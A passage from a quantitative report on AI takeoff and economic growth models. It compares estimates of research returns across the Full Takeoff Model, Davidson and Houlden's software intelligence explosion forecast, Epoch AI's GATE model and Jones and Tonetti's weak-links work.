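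One can use economy-wide returns to estimate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in ten years. With λ = 3/4, Bloom and colleagues' growth rates imply β of about 2.4, so r is about 0.31. If TFP keeps growing at 1.65 percent a year, it rises about 5.2-fold in a century. For that rise to happen in ten years, research effort would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year, ending about 8,500 times as large, or jump once, about 660-fold, at the start of the decade. These increases are enormous by the standards of human research, but 2.5-fold yearly growth is much slower than the AI trends that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

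If effort grew fivefold every year, the same equation would raise technology about 37-fold in a decade, or about 47-fold if technology growth started at 3 percent instead of 1.65 percent. If effort instead grew fivefold over the whole decade, technology would improve by only about 27 percent, compared with 18 percent at the usual pace.

These calculations treat cognitive labour as if it were all of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be uneven because mathematics and computer science can advance through reasoning and simulation, while drug development and particle physics need slow or expensive experiments. The US estimate of r is based on spending that paid for laboratories and equipment as well as cognitive labour. If AI multiplied only the cognitive labour, technology would improve less than the equation suggests.

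This kind of calculation also leaves out any feedback from technology to research effort, which grows at a rate the forecaster supplies. The growth rate of technology then settles at r times the growth rate of effort, about 65 percent a year in the fivefold case. A lower r makes progress slower, but no value of r separates an explosion from a slowdown, so the calculation can't show whether AI progress would sustain itself.

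Leaving out the feedback is reasonable for a short period in which AI companies can keep raising their spending, but harder to defend over a decade. If the computing power used for training kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it would increase about 3.4 million-fold in ten years, which would require far better chips, a far larger economy to pay for them, or both. Better algorithms come from research, so their threefold yearly gains would continue only if research effort grew fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding more.

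## Takeoff models that use returns from software and chips

Compute-centred takeoff models calculate how fast software and chips will improve from the amount of research on each, so they need a separate r for each. The US figure of 0.32 would be wrong for both because it describes how TFP responds to all American research, most of which has nothing to do with AI. A software-only loop accelerates only if r is above 1, so using 0.32 would rule out acceleration without considering any evidence about software.

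### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model with Open Philanthropy in 2023. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He calls this interval the takeoff.

The model measures AI development in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. For the largest training run,

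effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of the three terms therefore add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

The model then uses a schedule to convert effective compute into automation. In Davidson's best guess, AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after 10^36. This 10,000-fold gap is very uncertain, and he considers anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. Progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times larger, suggested to him a gap of about 100,000-fold, while comparisons of brain size and ability suggested about 100-fold. He sets slightly lower compute requirements for AI research than for other work, so research is automated first.

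Software and hardware each have their own idea production function. A is the efficiency of algorithms for software and computation per dollar for hardware. Research effort combines people, AI workers and a third input that neither people nor AI workers can replace. This input is computing power for experiments in software research and physical equipment in hardware research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out a similar production function for the economy's goods and services.

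If AI automates half of the research tasks and people move to the remaining tasks, research effort at least doubles, and it can rise up to eightfold if AI labour is unlimited. Equipment still limits research after AI automates all the cognitive work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with today's equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise economic output only about sixfold.

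These pieces form a loop in which research raises effective compute, larger training runs automate more tasks, and automation increases research effort. Davidson assumes that once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, investors recognise its economic potential and spending on research and chips starts to grow faster, which speeds up the loop.

Davidson fixes the growth of labour and general productivity (TFP) in advance, and together they make output grow by about 3 percent a year without AI. Automation adds to output, which leaves more money for chips, but AI never speeds up research in medicine, materials or any other field outside software and hardware. The model therefore needs no economy-wide r. Leaving out AI's effect on other research matters little during a takeoff of a few years, because ordinary productivity growth would add little to the budget for chips in that time. But it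 makes the model a poor guide to output after full automation, when AI could be doing research in every field.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 5 years when automation feeds back into research and output, but it would last about 12 years if AI automated nothing along the way. Epoch AI worked with Davidson and coded the model. It also summarised 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In Davidson's summary, the median takeoff is 2.9 years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5.

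### Where the defaults of 5 and 1.25 come from

For hardware, Davidson fitted a semi-endogenous model to past research spending and found that each doubling of cumulative spending produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. This agrees with the r of about 5 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for chip density.

Hardware responds slowly to new money even with such a high r, because its β is low. Davidson expects spending on hardware research to grow by about 17 percent a year once investors take notice. With r = 5, computation per dollar would eventually grow by 85 percent a year. But progress depends on accumulated research, which had been growing by only about 5 percent a year, so at first computation per dollar doubles only about every three years. The growth rate of accumulated research would take around eight years to pass 10 percent.

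The software value of r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research spending. Davidson assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, which is growth of about 28 percent a year. An r of 1.25 therefore implies that research spending had been growing by about 22 percent a year. He describes his estimate of spending growth as shaky.

The doubling time of 2.5 years was deliberately cautious. Most measurements in individual fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but Davidson followed Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting framework by Ajeya Cotra, in assuming that algorithms for training general AI improve more slowly. With the same growth in spending, a doubling time of two years would give an r of about 1.6, and one year would give about 3.1.

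When the model came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that an r of 2.5 was more consistent with the evidence. This is twice Davidson's default and corresponds to efficiency doubling every 15 months. When Kokotajlo ran the model with this value, it reached a singularity in mid-2028. He had also cut the training requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to 3 × 10^29 and the gap from 10,000 to 100, so the date is weak evidence about the effect of r.

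Kokotajlo's number fits the measured doubling times better. Davidson defends the lower one by arguing that progress on narrow tasks may not carry over to general AI, and he accepts that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. But he did not apply this caution when he argued that superintelligence would probably arrive less than a year after AI matched human professionals. There he wrote that software was already doubling roughly once a year. Neither value shows how much of the measured progress came from researchers and how much from the growing supply of computing power.

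### Estimates for five kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for each of five fields of software. Two are branches of AI: computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error). The others are computer chess, SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true), and linear programming (which finds the best way to allocate limited resources).

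| Field | Efficiency doubles about every | What counts as research input | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | Authors of papers on both computer vision and deep learning | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | Authors of papers on reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | Authors of papers on Boolean satisfiability | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
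| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | Authors of papers on linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | 15 months | Tests of proposed changes to the program | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |

The chess interval is an approximation from the standard error of 0.15. The other values of r are medians.

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Erdil and colleagues inferred the doubling time for SAT solvers indirectly, from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and another paper's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

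Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the engine's strength and a daily record of tests. The number of tests and the engine's strength did not rise in step, so Erdil and colleagues could estimate λ and β separately, at about 0.39 and 0.48. They also found that research input had a statistically significant effect on progress (p ≈ 0.004), which they could not show for US TFP. But the number of tests is closer to a measure of experimental computing than to a count of researchers. If automated programmers suggested ten times as many changes but the computers could not test any more than before, this input would not rise.

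For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They started with a wide probability distribution for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that rate. The updated distribution is much narrower, but they cannot tell from one data point whether the idea production function describes the field at all. The estimate also depends on the starting distribution. For linear programming, dividing the two growth rates gives 1.51, while the median after updating is 1.08.

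Counting authors also has problems, particularly in computer vision, which later forecasts rely on most. Dividing efficiency growth by author growth gives an r of about 1.45, which implies that the number of authors grew by roughly 64 percent a year. Deep learning for vision was a young field in 2012, so a broader count of researchers might have grown much more slowly. If it had grown by 30 percent a year, the same progress would imply an r of about 3. The author count also omits company researchers who don't publish, which could bias the estimate either way.

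### Adjusting the estimates for automated research

Eth and Davidson used evidence of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared the rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1. They argued that the first AI systems able to do all AI research might therefore produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, even with a fixed stock of chips.

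Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to turn this into a forecast of size and speed. Their research effort combines cognitive labour, L, with computing power for experiments, C:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

They use r for α·λ/β, the return to labour alone when computing power is fixed. In this report r means λ/β, so their quantity is α·r, called the labour return here. Progress accelerates if the labour return exceeds 1. This is the same condition as r·a > 1 for partly automated research, with chips in place of the fixed human staff. Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so r is 2.4 and the labour return is 1.2.

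They did not measure 1.2 directly. They began with the computer-vision estimate and made five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Labour return afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run also count (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing (× 0.75) | 3 |
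| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030, as software gets closer to its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The first adjustment converts gains in training efficiency into gains in research capacity. Efficiency measures how much computation it takes to train a model to a given standard, but the loop depends on how much research the resulting AI can do. A developer can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a better model, which also needs less computation to run than a model trained with twice the physical compute. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. They chose 2, since small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5.

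The fraction 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch estimates that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while an OpenAI estimate that holds performance at a fixed level puts the doubling time at 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to growing hardware, which let researchers find algorithms that work only at scales nobody had been able to try. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would run out of new scales to explore.

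For the last adjustment, they assume that the labour return falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits. Most other technologies have lower returns than software, and they expect software to become more like those technologies as it matures. Their estimate uses the broader record of research only in this adjustment.

The final labour return of 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 because the adjustments nearly cancel. The upward ones multiply the estimate by 2.9 and the downward ones divide it by 3.4. Each involves a good deal of judgement, so the closeness does not confirm the original estimate. Using 1.7 instead of 2 for the first adjustment, with the other factors unchanged, gives a final return of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts the probability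 of acceleration at just under 60 percent.

### How much of the progress came from computing power?

The most serious objection to these estimates is that AI researchers had far more computing power each year, so some of the progress credited to having more researchers may have come from running more experiments. Erdil and colleagues name computing power for experiments as an input that a count of researchers could miss.

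The size of the error follows from the production function. With steady growth,

growth of A = r × [α × (growth of researchers) + (1−α) × (growth of compute)]

Dividing the growth of A by the growth in the number of researchers alone attributes compute's contribution to researchers. If α = 0.5 and the two inputs grow at the same rate, the estimated labour return is twice the true value. If compute grows faster than the number of researchers, the overestimate is larger.

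*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* applies this correction with rough figures for an AI lab. Software efficiency grows by 110 percent a year, the number of researchers by 85 percent and compute by 130 percent, and compute's share in research is two thirds. Dividing software growth by researcher growth alone gives 110/85 ≈ 1.3, which would mean acceleration. Weighted by their shares, the two inputs together grow by 115 percent a year, so r is about 0.96. Multiplying this by labour's share of one third gives 0.32, which is far too low for a software-only loop to accelerate.

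Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate only from 4 to 3 for this reason. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers have not been able to run more experiments of that size. They also think that improvements made after the main training run depend less on large experiments. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would let automated researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

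A cut from 4 to 3 looks too small on its own, but the adjustment for larger hardware also removes progress that came from extra computing power. Together, the two adjustments divide the estimate by about 2.4, close to the roughly 2.5 required at the lab's growth rates. With α = 0.5, the cut alone would be correct only if useful computing power had grown a third as fast as the number of researchers.

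The remaining disagreement is mostly about α, compute's share of research input. If α is two thirds instead of a half, the formula divides the estimate by about 4. Replacing both adjustments with this correction, and then letting returns worsen by the same proportion as before, brings the final labour return to about 0.7. The same calculation with α = 0.5 gives 1.1. Whether the central estimate implies acceleration therefore depends on which value of α is right, and neither value comes from a direct measurement. The calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and compute, which is disputed.

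### From the returns to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much cognitive labour, but they expect software progress to speed up only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of about 10 to 28. The production function gives about 15, because extra copies partly duplicate each other's work and experiments still need chips.

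After this initial jump, the labour return determines how the pace changes. Write x for the labour return and p for the percentage rise in the pace of progress from one percent more labour. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(p × (1/x − 1))

times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3. They also assume that x falls steadily to zero as software improves, so acceleration stops when x drops below 1. The table applies these rules to the lowest, median and highest values in their range.

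| Initial labour return | Time for the next doubling | Acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | never begins |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | a sixth of the way to the limit |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 72% of the way to the limit |

At the median, progress accelerates so slowly that it would be hard to distinguish from a constant pace. Their median assumption is that software can improve 100-billion-fold before reaching its limits, in which case progress begins to slow after training efficiency has improved roughly 70-fold. They consider limits from a million-fold to ten-quadrillion-fold, and say this part of the model involves a fair amount of guesswork.

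Davidson and Houlden express the results in years of recent AI progress. They assume that software and compute have each contributed half of that progress, so software has to advance by six years' worth to replace three years of progress from both. Their simulations give these probabilities:

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
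| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The returns to research have surprisingly little effect on the one-year results. If software progress jumped to a new pace and stayed there, a speed-up of more than 6 times would be enough for three years of AI progress in one year, and more than 20 times would be enough for ten. Under Davidson and Houlden's distribution for the initial speed-up, the probabilities of these speed-ups are about 60 and 17 percent, almost the same as the results of the full simulation. Progress accelerates in some runs of the simulation and slows down in others, and over a year these effects roughly cancel out.

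Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results. At a constant pace, the probability of three years' progress in four months would be about 21 percent instead of 41 percent. Ten years' progress would be impossible, because it requires a speed-up of 60 and the highest initial speed-up is 32. A forecaster who doubts that the labour return exceeds 1 should therefore lower the probability of such rapid progress in four months much more than the probability of one unusually fast year.

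Two complications make little difference to the result. Training a new generation of AI takes time, so a developer may have to use some software gains to shorten training rather than to make the AI more capable. Including this changes the one-year probabilities by only a percentage point or two. Less capable AI may also find many of the easier improvements before research is fully automated, leaving fewer for the period the model covers. Davidson and Houlden simulate a gradual build-up to full automation and still consider it likely that AI makes three years of progress in one year, but unlikely that it makes ten.

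Their forecast could also be too low because they hold the stock of chips constant after full automation, although they expect it to keep growing. More chips would allow more experiments and larger training runs, so AI could advance faster than it would through software research alone, even if the labour return were below 1.

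## Integrated models of AI, investment and output

Holding the stock of chips constant isolates the effect of software, but a company whose AI improves can usually earn more and buy more chips. Integrated models calculate, in a single simulation, how much the economy produces, how much of that goes into chips and research, which tasks AI takes over as a result, and how much extra output this brings. The Full Takeoff Model contains a simple version of this loop, but Davidson decided in advance how quickly investors would raise their spending, whereas in a fully integrated model spending depends on the expected payoff.

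In models that track how research is funded, a field with a low r can keep progressing for decades if gains in other fields pay for more research. Research in such a field gets harder quickly, so its own discoveries may never produce enough extra effort to sustain progress. Whether growth accelerates then depends on how the fields are connected as well as on r in each of them.

### How GATE works

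*GATE* (2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI built as an online simulator. Its three modules cover AI development, automation and the wider economy.

The AI development module turns money into effective compute. The economy can spend on chips, research into better chips or research into better software. Better software immediately makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware helps only as new chips replace old ones. Chips lose about 30 percent of their value each year. Chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised equipment, so Epoch AI assumes that the cost of expanding the chip stock rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion.

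The automation module links training compute to the tasks AI can do, using the same kind of schedule as the Full Takeoff Model. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much training compute as the start of automation, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. Developers can also compensate for a smaller training run by using more computation on each task. Using 100 times more computation per task can replace 10 to 100 times more training. Compute not used for training powers "digital workers", which do the automated tasks.

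The economic module combines those tasks with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. With the default settings,

output = A · (labour tasks)^0.65 · (capital)^0.35

The labour tasks have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. If AI supplied unlimited labour for 90 percent of tasks and capital were unchanged, output would rise about 45-fold with displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, but only tenfold if they could not move. The model assumes free movement by default, which Epoch AI acknowledges may make the economic effects come too fast.

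An imaginary planner decides how much of each year's output people consume and how much they invest in ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides computing power between training and running AI. The planner maximises a typical household's well-being over time, discounting the future by 5 percent a year and giving less weight to an extra dollar as people get richer. Under the standard rule for such a planner, an investment must return about 5 percent a year plus 1.45 times the growth rate of consumption per person. Rapid growth therefore discourages some of the investment it makes possible. If consumption per person grew by 30 percent a year, the planner would reject any investment that returned less than about 48 percent.

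The planner knows how automation will unfold and counts every benefit of research, including benefits a company could not profit from. Real investors would probably spend less. Epoch AI offers two optional corrections. One makes the planner underestimate the returns to research. The other makes the planner uncertain whether automation will stall before it is complete, and lets the planner learn as AI improves.

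### The returns to hardware research in GATE

GATE has separate idea production functions for hardware and software. Both measure research effort as total research spending, not the number of researchers.

For hardware, the default values are λ = 0.14 and β = 0.0769, so r is about 1.8, well below the 5 in the Full Takeoff Model. Both parameters are also very small, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10 percent. If the budget started growing at a different rate, hardware progress would take about three decades to make half of the eventual adjustment.

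The starting values imply that computation per dollar grows by about 27 percent a year. With r = 1.8, research spending has to grow by about 15 percent a year to keep up that pace. The economy could afford this for a long time, because spending on hardware research starts at $100 billion a year, less than a tenth of a percent of world output. If output grew by 3 percent a year, research spending would take nearly 40 years to reach 9 percent of output. If AI made output grow by 15 percent a year, that share would not have to rise.

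GATE also caps hardware efficiency, by default at 100,000 times today's level, which makes the true returns lower than the published exponents λ and β suggest. The model multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale. At the start, this is equivalent to adding 0.087 to β, which more than doubles β and cuts r to about 0.85. After hardware has improved 300-fold, r is below 0.6. To keep up the initial pace, research spending would have to grow by about 32 percent a year at first, and by more later.

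Epoch AI says there is still very limited evidence on the research parameters of models like GATE. For hardware, GATE lets users set λ anywhere from 0.0625 to 1 and β anywhere from 0.01 to 1, so r could be as low as 0.06 or as high as 100. For software, Epoch AI cites measured efficiency doubling times of 9 to 16 months, but calculating r from these also requires the growth rate of research effort.

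*GATE* offers illustrative scenarios instead of a central forecast. Its most general result is that AI gradually turns labour into an input that can be accumulated, because investment can buy more digital workers. In models of this kind, growth typically levels off at a high rate after full automation.

### What GATE leaves out

The levelling off depends on GATE leaving out research in the rest of the economy. AI improves software and chips in the model, but total factor productivity stays constant, whereas it grows steadily in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. AI in GATE therefore cannot raise output by discovering a better drug or a cheaper battery.

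The default settings also contain no fixed inputs such as land, so if general research were included, even an economy-wide r far below 0.32 could replace the levelling off with runaway growth. One reason Epoch AI gives for leaving it out is that consumption would grow without limit for many parameter values, which makes the planner's problem hard to solve unless the model also includes limits on energy and raw materials. Epoch AI acknowledges that leaving out general research may make its estimates too conservative.

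Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and thought some of its assumptions were "fatal" because they effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than people. He thought it handled the reinvestment of AI profits in chip factories better than earlier models did. The fastest preset scenario he tried, labelled the 95th percentile, was much slower than his own median forecast. He had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, and was not sure whether different settings could represent his views.

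The equations largely support his objection. Because research effort is measured in dollars, a dollar buys the same amount of effort whether it pays a person or a much cheaper AI. Suppose instead that the number of AI researchers a dollar buys rises in proportion to hardware efficiency, H. Effort is then spending × H, and the idea production function becomes

growth of H = constant × (spending)^λ × H^(λ−β)

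Users could imitate this effect by subtracting λ from β. With the hardware defaults, that gives 0.0769 − 0.14 ≈ −0.06, which is below GATE's minimum of 0.01. Epoch AI argues that total spending becomes a more suitable measure as AI takes over research, and that users can lower λ if they expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck. But lowering λ makes research less responsive to money and does not represent cheaper researchers.

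Greenblatt also asked whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories. In GATE, AI can do this only by making more money available, because the cost of rapid expansion follows a fixed formula. He also noted that the model has no separate category for research experiments, which he believed used more computing power than final training runs or useful work. His doubt about software nearing its limits has a clearer answer, because GATE gives software the same kind of ceiling as hardware.

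### Fields of research that improve one another

In Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model, progress in one field can make research in another more productive, and higher output can fund research in all of them. Growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

An example with two fields shows how the condition works. Suppose AI does all research on software and chips, while spending stays constant. The number of AI researchers rises by 1 percent if software becomes 1 percent more efficient. It also rises by 1 percent if a dollar buys 1 percent more computation, once new chips have replaced the old ones. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 1 percent more AI researchers eventually improve software by 0.7 percent and chips by 0.5 percent.

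| Initial improvement | Resulting improvement in software | Resulting improvement in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1% better chips | 0.7% | 0.5% |

If only software could improve, a 1 percent gain would lead to another 0.7 percent, then 0.49 percent, and so on, for a total of about 3.3 percent. If only chips could improve, the total would be 2 percent. When both can improve, 1 percent more researchers make software 0.7 percent better and chips 0.5 percent better, which together allow 1.2 percent more researchers. The next round allows 1.44 percent more, so growth accelerates even though it would fade if only one field could improve.

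The general test treats the table as a matrix. As the matrix is applied repeatedly, the gains in the two fields settle into a constant proportion, and each round of gains becomes a constant multiple of the one before. In this example, the proportion is 7 to 5 and the multiple is 1.2. The multiple is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if it is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The same test works for any number of fields that all affect one another, directly or indirectly. With a single field, it reduces to the condition for a single loop.

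For two fields that would each fade alone, growth accelerates if

(effect of software on chips) × (effect of chips on software) > (1 − effect of software on itself) × (1 − effect of chips on itself)

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If both connections were half as strong, the left side would be about 0.09, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.91 and growth would fade. If better chips helped software research but better software did not help chip research, the eigenvalue would be 0.7, the same as for software alone. A field with high returns can therefore keep growth in another from fading only if each field helps the other.

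Cunningham and colleagues build on this work and draw the connections as arrows in a diagram. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add up all the loops that lead from a technology back to its own improvement. The diagram makes it easy to see which measurement is missing. For example, a company might know how much its models have improved but not how much they speed up its research.

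In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of research in other fields produces a singularity within six years. They describe the simulation as simple and base it on trends in AI progress.

When software progress falls just short of sustaining itself, automating a small share of chip research can be enough to make growth accelerate, depending on the r for chips. Bloom and colleagues' data give an r of about 5 for chip density. If AI does 5 percent of chip research, 1 percent more AI researchers eventually improve chips by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. Better chips and better software both add to the number of AI researchers, so software has to contribute only 0.75 percent instead of 1 percent for growth to accelerate. With GATE's hardware r of 1.8 and no ceiling, chips contribute 0.09 percent and software has to contribute 0.91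 percent.

General technology contributes much less. At r = 0.32, automating 5 percent of research improves technology by only 0.016 percent for each 1 percent rise in the number of AI researchers. Even if people still do 65 percent of production and the extra output pays for more capital, the feedback is only about 0.025. The low economy-wide r has little effect on the forecast here, because the acceleration comes from software and chips.

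But chip progress responds slowly to changes in research effort. With a β of 0.2 and growth of 35 percent a year, it takes about ten years to make half of the adjustment to faster growth in effort. With returns like these, a singularity within six years would have to come mostly from software, and the added contribution from chips would matter more later.

### Weak links in production and research

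The numbers in the two-field example stay constant only if AI can do every step of the research. Suppose people must still do 10 percent of the steps, and the elasticity of substitution between steps is one half. When there are as many AI researchers as human ones, 1 percent more AI researchers raise research effort by 0.99 percent. When there are 81 times as many, they raise it by only 0.5 percent, because the human steps have become more of a bottleneck. The eigenvalue of 1.2 falls below 1 once AI researchers outnumber people by about 16 to 1. If people did only 1 percent of the steps, the ratio would have to reach about 2,000 to 1.

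Jones expects such weak links to delay the economic effects of AI for a long time. In the journal version of his essay, *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. He also notes that desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive. The title of a Conversable Economist post, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), gives the blog's reading of the essay's practical message.

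The underlying model comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which divides the work of major US sectors into tasks and estimates how productivity has changed in each. They find that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing comparable tasks. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave at Princeton.

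Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with weak links in both production and research. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in an early version output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, 4 percent is less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Jones and Tonetti warn in a later draft that the numbers may still change.

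Jones illustrates the effect of weak links by imagining infinite software. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and if the elasticity of substitution is about one half, an infinite amount would make people only about 2 percent richer. If the elasticity were 0.8, the gain would be about 8 percent. More importantly, the 2 percent covers only what software does now. AI that could do most office work would affect a much larger share of the economy, so the example is of little use for predicting the effects of new automation.

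Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) largely accepts the model but disputes how fast automation will come. Jones's examples of work that will take decades to automate include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, while Jones's slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor thinks this difference probably explains almost all of their disagreement about growth.

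A simple calculation suggests how much the speed of automation affects growth. Suppose again that the elasticity is one half, AI labour is practically unlimited for automated tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 2 percent a year, output grows by about 4 percent a year, even without new technology. For growth to exceed 30 percent a year, that share has to shrink by more than 12 percent a year.

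## How far the forecasts move when the returns change

Changing the returns to research can change whether a model forecasts accelerating growth at all, which depends only on which side of the threshold r falls. It can also change the forecast number of years before growth becomes explosive, which every change in r affects, however far r is from the threshold. The first effect is fairly clear in most of the published models, but the second is reported for few of them.

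### From 10 percent growth to 30

The fully automated economy with constant parameters gives a simple formula for the timing. As before, research effort is proportional to the accumulable inputs K, and there is no wear and tear. Once technology and K grow in a constant ratio, the growth rate of K rises each year by

[(λ − βν)/(1 + β)] × (growth rate of K)²

Output growth is technology growth plus (1−ν) times the growth of K. With the ratio constant, this comes to (1 + β + λ − βν)/(1 + β) times the growth of K. Output growth, g, therefore follows the same kind of equation:

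yearly rise in g = g²/(1 + b), where b = (1 + β)/(λ − βν)

This means that 1/g falls by the same amount, 1/(1 + b), every year. The time g takes to rise from 10 percent to 30 percent is

years = (1 + b) × (1/0.10 − 1/0.30) ≈ 6.7 × (1 + b)

The table gives the result for λ = 1.

| β | r | No fixed inputs | Fixed share 0.1 | Fixed share 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 years | 21 years | 23 years |
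| 3.1 | 0.32 | 34 years | 46 years | 79 years |
| 5 | 0.2 | 47 years | 87 years | never |

Without fixed inputs, a fivefold change in β only a little more than doubles the wait. With a fixed share of 0.2, the same change means that an acceleration that would have come after 23 years never happens. The wait is much more sensitive to r near the threshold, because the feedback there barely outweighs the rising difficulty of research.

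When ν is zero, b equals 1/λ + 1/r, so duplication and rising difficulty each add a separate delay. Even if research never got harder, the rise from 10 to 30 percent would take 13 years at λ = 1. Lowering λ to 0.4, and β to 1.5 to keep fitting Bloom and colleagues' growth rates, lengthens the forecast from 34 years to 48, although r falls only from 0.32 to about 0.26.

With a fixed share of 0.1, growth accelerates across the whole range Erdil and colleagues estimate for r in the US, from roughly 0.14 to 0.36. But with λ = 1, the wait is about 42 years at the top of the range and almost 200 years at the bottom. The statistical uncertainty is therefore small enough to judge whether AI could make growth accelerate, but too large to judge whether growth would become explosive this century.

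Two of the formula's assumptions make the waits too long for some versions of the model. If research receives a constant share of output, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's version, instead of a constant share of K, the wait falls from 34 years to 27. Accounting for wear and tear also shortens the wait somewhat, because part of investment only replaces worn-out machines, so a 1 percent rise in total investment raises net growth by more than 1 percent.

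Starting at 10 percent growth leaves out the slowest part of the path. With β = 3.1 and no fixed inputs, an economy already on this path would need about 119 years to go from 3 percent growth to 10 percent. So this feedback alone can't justify a forecast of explosive growth within a few decades of full automation. Automation also has to raise growth quickly at the start by adding many AI workers. For the feedback to then reach explosive growth in 20 years, roughly what Davidson allowed in 2021, automation would first have to raise growth to about 14 percent at β = 3.1 with no fixed inputs, or about 16 percent with a fixed share of 0.1.

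These models can produce an initial jump of that size. Erdil and Besiroglu's version without technological progress reaches 30 percent growth as soon as AI workers are cheap enough. If the jump is that large, the returns to research affect only how far growth rises above 30 percent.

### The accelerated decade, recalculated

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario has research effort growing fivefold every year for a decade. They take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 and start technology growth at 1.25 percent a year, the rate at which these values balance 4 percent growth in research effort. The idea production function has an exact solution for this case. With technology starting at 1,

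A^β after ten years = 1 + β × 0.0125 × (5^(10λ) − 1)/(λ × ln 5)

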